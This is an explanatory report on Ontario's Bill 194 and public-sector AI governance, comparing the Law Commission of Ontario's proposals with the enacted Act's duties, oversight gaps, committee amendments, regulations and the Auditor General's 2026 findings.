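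This was stricter than the European proposal, which allowed high-risk systems that met certain conditions. The list also included software for ranking job applicants and dispatching ambulances, so a pause would have had drawbacks. In 2024 the LCO repeated the request, asking for the pause to last until Bill 194 "and accompanying regulations" were adopted. There are still no AI regulations, so the pause would still be in effect if the province had agreed.

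The LCO thought it would be best to list permanent bans in the statute, but it declined to propose a definitive list. It said it had learned from its consultations how much public participation matters on this subject. More than 20 American jurisdictions had banned or limited facial recognition in various ways, and the LCO took their experience as evidence that the details were difficult. It still named nine kinds of system that it thought the province should strongly consider banning, including facial recognition for surveillance, predictive policing, emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics).

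A second list named uses to treat as high-risk from the start. Some entries were specific, such as child protection and tax, but the list also included "administrative decisions" and any government decision "that impacts an individual". Those two entries would make most government uses of AI high-risk and leave the lower levels nearly empty.

Glover's amendment 12 would have added a list of banned uses to the Act. Several matched bans the LCO had proposed, including those on social scoring and scraping faces from the internet. But the first item was "automated decision making" of any kind, which the LCO had never proposed to ban outright. Riddell said the amendment was too restrictive and could block beneficial uses, which was a fair criticism of the ban on automated decision making but a weak one of the others. The committee could not remove that ban and keep the rest, because the House's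 time limits on the bill did not allow changes during the meeting. It voted down the whole amendment, six to one.

Cabinet can still ban uses by regulation. But the Auditor General of Ontario reported in May 2026 that the responsible ministry had not identified any practice or area in which the government should prohibit AI.

The LCO also objected to exempting ("grandfathering") systems already in use, writing that "risk is risk" regardless of when a system was deployed. The 2024 Act contains no such exemption. Section 5(1) covers bodies that already "use" AI as well as those that intend to, although cabinet could leave older systems out of the prescribed circumstances. The LCO's own draft did not fit its objection well. Its main duties applied "prior to deployment", which set no deadline for systems already running, and the LCO addressed existing systems in a separate recommendation without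 statutory wording.

### Privacy assessments under Schedule 2

Schedule 2 of Bill 194 partly matches the LCO's impact assessments. It amends the provincial privacy Act to require institutions to prepare a written privacy assessment before they collect personal information. The assessment must cover the risks to individuals and the steps the institution will take to reduce them. This duty applies unless regulations provide otherwise, whereas the AI duties in Schedule 1 apply only if regulations provide for them.

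An AI system that uses personal information may therefore get some scrutiny under Schedule 2. But this scrutiny covers only how an institution handles the information, and a system can protect everyone's data while treating some groups unfairly. Schedule 2 does not amend the municipal Act, so the new duty does not apply to cities.

### A hypothetical example: scoring benefit fraud

Suppose that an Ontario city buys an AI tool to detect benefit fraud. The tool learns from past investigations and gives each recipient a score, and caseworkers investigate the people with the highest scores. Under the LCO's November draft, the city would have to go through these steps:

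1. The city checks whether section 5 applies. It does, because the draft covers every public sector entity that uses AI.
2. The city describes the tool's purpose and the statutory objective it serves. If officials later want to use the scores to allocate housing, they have to account for a new purpose.
3. It assesses the effects on privacy, human rights and procedural fairness. The assessment might find that past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, so that the tool gives people there higher scores.
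4. It finds the tool's risk category in the provincial regulations. The category would probably be high, since benefits decisions are on the LCO's high-risk list.
5. It arranges the safeguards for that category, such as an independent audit. If the tool performed like the Danish welfare fraud system, the audit should reveal that about 920 of every 1,000 investigations led to no punishment.
6. It posts the assessment, the audit results and a plain-language description on the provincial registry before launch.
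7. It notifies people when the tool has helped to make a decision about them, and tells them of any right to contest it.

The last step is uncertain for someone the city investigates and then clears, because the draft does not settle whether opening an investigation counts as a "decision". Steps 4 to 6 also depend on cabinet making the regulations, although the draft would have required cabinet to set the risk categories.

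The enacted section 5 imposes no duties on the city because Cabinet has not prescribed the city as an entity the section covers. The city can therefore launch the tool without an assessment, a registry entry or a notice under the Act. The Human Rights Code, municipal privacy law and the general duty of procedural fairness still apply, but a recipient who does not know about the tool will find it hard to rely on them.

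Now suppose that cabinet prescribes cities and fraud scoring. The city then has to do the following:

1. Under section 5(2), it publishes the information that the regulations specify.
2. Under section 5(3), it develops its own accountability framework, following any rules on form and content.
3. Under section 5(4), it takes the prescribed steps to manage risk. If cabinet has prescribed none, it need not take any.
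4. Under sections 5(5) and 5(6), it follows any further requirements and checks that no regulation bans the tool.

Human oversight under section 6 would need a separate regulation. Cabinet could use its powers to reproduce most of the LCO's seven steps for this city, or to require only a sentence on the city's website and a framework that the city designs itself.

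## Oversight, enforcement and the rules now in force

In the fraud-scoring example, both lists of steps assume that the city follows the law. If the city skips a step, someone has to notice and be able to act. The LCO wanted an independent officer to do this. The 2024 Act does not create one, and cabinet has not yet imposed any enforceable AI duties on public bodies.

### A commissioner, a named official and a review

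In 2021 the Law Commission of Ontario listed independent oversight among the subjects a statute should cover, but it did not describe the overseer. Most of its concrete requests that year were about developing good rules. It asked for a multidisciplinary expert task force to advise the government on turning its commitments into law. It wanted Ontario to work on national standards with the federal government, other provinces and municipalities, since their responsibilities overlap. It also asked the province to publish performance measures so people could see whether the framework was meeting its goals.

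None of these requests was among the LCO's ten recommendations in November 2024. A task force was probably more useful before there was a bill to amend. Omitting the performance measures mattered more, because the November draft had each public body monitor its own systems, but nobody would have measured whether the province's rules were working as a whole, except in a review of the Act.

By then the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) wanted the law to make specific people responsible for AI. Its main proposal was an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, an officer of the legislature like the Auditor General. A panel with one member from each recognised party would have had to agree unanimously on a candidate, so the governing party could not normally have chosen one alone. The LCO had reason to be careful about the office's independence, because many critics had complained that the commissioner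 proposed in the stalled federal AI bill lacked it.

The LCO argued for a commissioner on the grounds that the people affected by AI systems cannot police them, an argument it took from a report by the New Zealand Law Foundation. Someone who loses a benefit may not know that software was involved, and may not have the means to challenge it. Even a person with a good lawyer usually sees only one case. Someone would need access to the records of many cases to notice that a tool singles out one neighbourhood, or that most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

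This is a good argument for an independent overseer, but not necessarily for a new one. The Privacy Commissioner already had an office and, according to opposition members of the committee, wanted to oversee the law. The LCO did not explain why it preferred a separate commissioner. One possible reason is that discrimination and procedural fairness go well beyond privacy.

The draft also left the AI Commissioner's powers largely undefined. It gave the Commissioner whatever powers "this or any other Act" provided, but specified only a duty to review the Act. The LCO's explanatory text mentioned systemic oversight, policy guidance and "potentially, investigations". If the city in the example had launched its tool without an assessment, the Commissioner might have reported on it but could not have ordered the city to stop.

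The LCO also wanted a named official inside each organisation. Following the federal Directive, it gave the job to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, or to someone else the deputy head chose. Cities and school boards don't have these civil service positions, so the clause suited ministries better. A broader term such as "senior manager" would have fixed this.

Finally, under the LCO's proposals, the AI Commissioner would have had to hold a public review of the Act and its regulations within two years of their enactment. The federal Directive had already gone through three reviews, and after the third the Treasury Board extended it to services inside government. The LCO's deadline for reviewing the 2024 Act would have been 25 November 2026. The Commissioner would have had no AI regulations to review, but could have asked publicly why there were none.

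### Oversight at the committee

No committee member moved any of these three clauses. The opposition's amendments relied on the Privacy Commissioner instead. Glover's first amendment provided "for greater certainty" that the Commissioner had all her existing powers over the bodies the Act regulated. Glover thought this would let the Commissioner oversee the law, but the wording only preserved powers she had under other statutes. She probably could not have used it to enforce the AI duties.

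The government opposed even this. In the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's transcript of 21 November, Riddell said that Schedule 1 of the bill already gave the Privacy Commissioner oversight powers. But Schedule 1 does not mention her. Her new powers are in Schedule 2, which concerns personal information.

Will Bouma, another government member, suggested that the Privacy Commissioner resign, win a seat and become the minister if she wanted to oversee the legislation. He said he accepted independent officers who investigate and report, but that powers and duties belonged to elected members. Democratic accountability is a fair concern when a legislature creates a new regulator, but the Privacy Commissioner's office had been issuing orders to public bodies for decades, and the amendment gave her no new powers. Bouma's objection would not have ruled out the commissioner the LCO had in mind either,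 who would mostly have investigated and reported. The committee defeated the amendment, and the vote was not recorded because Glover asked for a recorded vote too late.

Amendment 4 came closer to the LCO's request. It called for public consultation on regulations and for a governance framework with "independent compliance reviews" of public bodies and a risk assessment before any of them developed or deployed AI. It did not specify who would do the reviews. The amendment failed, and it was the only proposal before the committee for regular outside checks on compliance with the Act.

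Another of Glover's amendments, number 16, would have helped an overseer learn about problems by letting anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach report it in confidence to the Privacy Commissioner or a designated officer. An employer who retaliated would have faced a fine of up to $5,000. Riddell answered that the Public Service of Ontario Act already protected whistle-blowers. That was reasonable for ministry staff, but the Act concerns the provincial public service, and the amendment would also have protected a city employee who reported a faulty fraud tool. The amendment lost by six votes to one.

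Amendment 18 would have had the Commissioner review the provincial privacy Act each year. Glover described it as an annual review of the bill, which would have been more frequent than the review the LCO wanted. Riddell called the amendment out of scope and a burden without additional benefit, and it lost by the same margin. Because the amendment concerned the privacy Act, the committee never voted on a review of the AI provisions.

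### What happens if a body breaks the rules

The Government of Ontario's consolidated text does not establish a commissioner, and it contains no review clause and no penalty for a body that ignores its AI duties. The nearest equivalent to a commissioner is the individual who must oversee an AI system under section 6. The section does not require this person to be independent, so a body could choose the manager who bought the system. However, section 7 lets cabinet assign roles to "specified individuals" in a body's accountability framework, and cabinet could use that power to create something like the LCO's named official.

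Sections 12 to 15 limit what anyone else can do about a breach:

- **Section 12** provides that the Act creates no private law duty of care. To win damages for negligence, a person has to show that the other side owed them such a duty. A resident therefore cannot sue a city on the ground that the Act itself created one, although duties under other law remain.
- **Section 13** keeps a decision valid even if the body that made it did not comply with the Act.
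- **Section 14** makes other Acts prevail in a conflict. The government cited this section as protection for the Human Rights Code, but it also gives priority to regulations made under other Acts. If a regulation on social assistance conflicted with a future AI regulation, the social assistance regulation would win.
- **Section 15** ranks directives from the Management Board of Cabinet, a cabinet committee, above directives under the Act. The minister can issue directives on cyber security and on children's technology but not on AI, so this section does not affect the AI provisions for now.

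Section 13 matters most to the person affected. Suppose cabinet prescribes the city in the example, and the city uses its tool to cut off someone's benefits without disclosing the tool. The city has breached section 5, but under section 13 the breach does not undo the cut. To challenge the cut, the recipient must first learn about the tool and then find another ground, such as procedural fairness or discrimination.

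Without section 13, a late registry entry might put thousands of otherwise sound decisions in doubt. But the section protects a decision after a serious breach as fully as after a trivial one, and a narrower clause could have distinguished between them. The LCO had pointed out that the bill contained no remedies, although the province had promised a process for challenging AI decisions. The committee approved sections 12 to 18 together, without debate.

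### The Privacy Commissioner's new powers

Schedule 2 contains stronger tools, but only for personal information. It lets the Privacy Commissioner review an institution's information practices under the provincial privacy Act. According to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024), it also widened the Act's offences to include improper collection and use of personal information as well as improper disclosure. The law firm Dentons noted that some of the privacy amendments were not due to take effect until July 2025.

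Glover tried to widen the review power. His amendment 23 would have let anyone with reasonable grounds complain about a breach, and amendment 26 would have let the Commissioner review "any person", not only an institution. That could have extended reviews to contractors that run AI systems for a ministry. Riddell did not debate either amendment, and the committee defeated both by six votes to one.

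The Commissioner's office can still oversee some uses of AI through privacy law. It expects contracts to state clearly whether an AI vendor may train its systems on personal information, and it expects assessments of privacy and algorithmic effects before a system goes into use. Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* that the office had already enforced these positions in a decision on biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University. But the office's review power, like the privacy assessments, does not cover discrimination by a tool that handles personal information lawfully.

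### What binds public bodies today

The 2024 Act came into force on 29 January 2025, according to Dentons, and the OECD's entry gives the same month. However, a government can proclaim some sections of an Act before others, and neither source deals separately with sections 5 to 8, the AI sections. Whether they are in force makes no practical difference for now, because no regulation has prescribed any bodies for them.

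The province has made two regulations under the Act, and both took effect on 1 July 2026. BLG's *Ontario introduces cyber and educational technology regulations* (2026) and the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page describe their requirements. The table lists them alongside the other rules that apply to public-sector AI.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Bearing on AI |
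|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 51/26, on cyber security | Most public hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies | Name a senior contact, assess cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No duties specific to AI |
| Regulation 52/26, on students' data | School boards | Give written notice when sharing a student's digital information with outside software | Covers AI software, but the notice need not mention AI |
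| Provincial privacy Act | Ministries, hospitals, universities and other provincial institutions | Assess privacy risks before collecting personal information | Applies when an AI system uses such information |
| Responsible Use of AI Directive | Ministries and provincial agencies | Use AI transparently, responsibly and accountably | Written for AI, but internal to government |

When the two regulations appeared in March 2026, the law firm Hicks Morley (2026) noted that Ontario had issued none on AI. The OECD's entry suggests that this was still true in September. Being on the cyber security list does not give a hospital AI duties, because section 5 applies only to bodies prescribed "for the purposes of this section".

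The cyber security regulation shows that the province can write detailed duties under this Act. Each body must designate a senior manager with authority over cyber security, much as the LCO wanted for AI. It must also complete its first assessment by July 2027 and send the ministry a summary of its scores and areas for improvement within 30 days. A similar regulation for AI would meet several of the LCO's requests, but it would not provide independent oversight. The summaries go to the ministry, and BLG described the province's role as that of a funder and potential partner, not an enforcer.

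The students' data regulation has a more direct effect on AI. If a school board gives a tutoring program information about a 14-year-old, it must tell the parents what it is disclosing, why, to which company, and how they can complain. This is close to the individual notice the LCO wanted. But the notice covers only the sharing of data, so the board does not have to explain how the program assesses the student.

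In April 2026, BLG expected the province to add privacy assessment requirements to the municipal privacy Act. Until such a change takes effect, the city in the example has no statutory duty to assess its fraud tool in advance.

### The Responsible Use of AI Directive

The directive is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI. The Government of Ontario describes it as a set of requirements and guiding principles for ministries and provincial agencies. It partly meets two of the LCO's requests. The LCO wanted the province, not each public body, to write the accountability rules, and the directive sets common rules for the bodies it covers. The LCO also wanted a registry, and the compulsory list of ministries' AI uses partly provides one.

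The directive falls short of the LCO's main request for legislation. Cabinet can change an internal directive without a vote or a public debate, and Scassa's point about the federal Directive applies here too, since a person harmed by a breach gains no right to enforce it. The province suggests that organisations outside its scope use the directive's principles to write their own AI policies, but does not require them to.

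The Privacy Commissioner's office has criticised the law since it passed. In December 2024, the Commissioner wrote that without statutory guardrails and explicit independent oversight, Bill 194 had "missed the opportunity to secure Ontarians' trust" in AI, according to Law360 Canada's *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*. In April 2026, Urosevic quoted Christopher Parsons, the office's director of research and technology, who praised the government's effort but called the 2024 Act "no more than an empty shell" because the key protections would have to come from regulations or standards. That description was accurate for AI but too sweeping for cyber security and students' data, on which the province had just made regulations.

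Parsons advised public bodies to follow existing principles in the meantime. His office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission had published six joint principles in January 2026. The principles use the Act's definition of AI, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Joint Principles for Responsible Use of AI Released*. They are meant for the whole public sector, including the cities and hospitals that the directive leaves out, but they are voluntary.

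### The Auditor General's findings

The Auditor General's May 2026 report gives some idea of how well the government managed AI without a dedicated overseer during the audit period, January to November 2025. Auditor General Shelley Spence concluded that the responsible ministry's procedures for managing AI in the public service were not consistently effective, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. CP24 (2026) reported that the province's AI strategy still lacked several key components and that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites.

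Training was another weakness. The broadcaster VOCM reported that only 3 percent of public service staff had completed an optional course on the responsible use of AI, which suggests that few will take one unless they have to. The LCO had listed employee training among its compulsory steps for managing risk.

The most worrying findings concerned AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write notes for doctors. An evaluation of 20 products found that they invented information, recorded prescriptions incorrectly and missed details about mental health. Canadian HR Reporter quoted a warning that the errors could lead to "inadequate or harmful treatment plans". VOCM reported that Spence found the evaluation of these products inadequate.

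Even a full set of regulations under section 5 might not have prevented this. Some users are family doctors, and many family practices are private businesses outside the Act's definition of a public sector entity. A legal duty to test AI products before approving them for purchase would have been more useful here. The LCO had included procurement in its 2021 list of subjects for the statute but did not draft a procurement clause in 2024.
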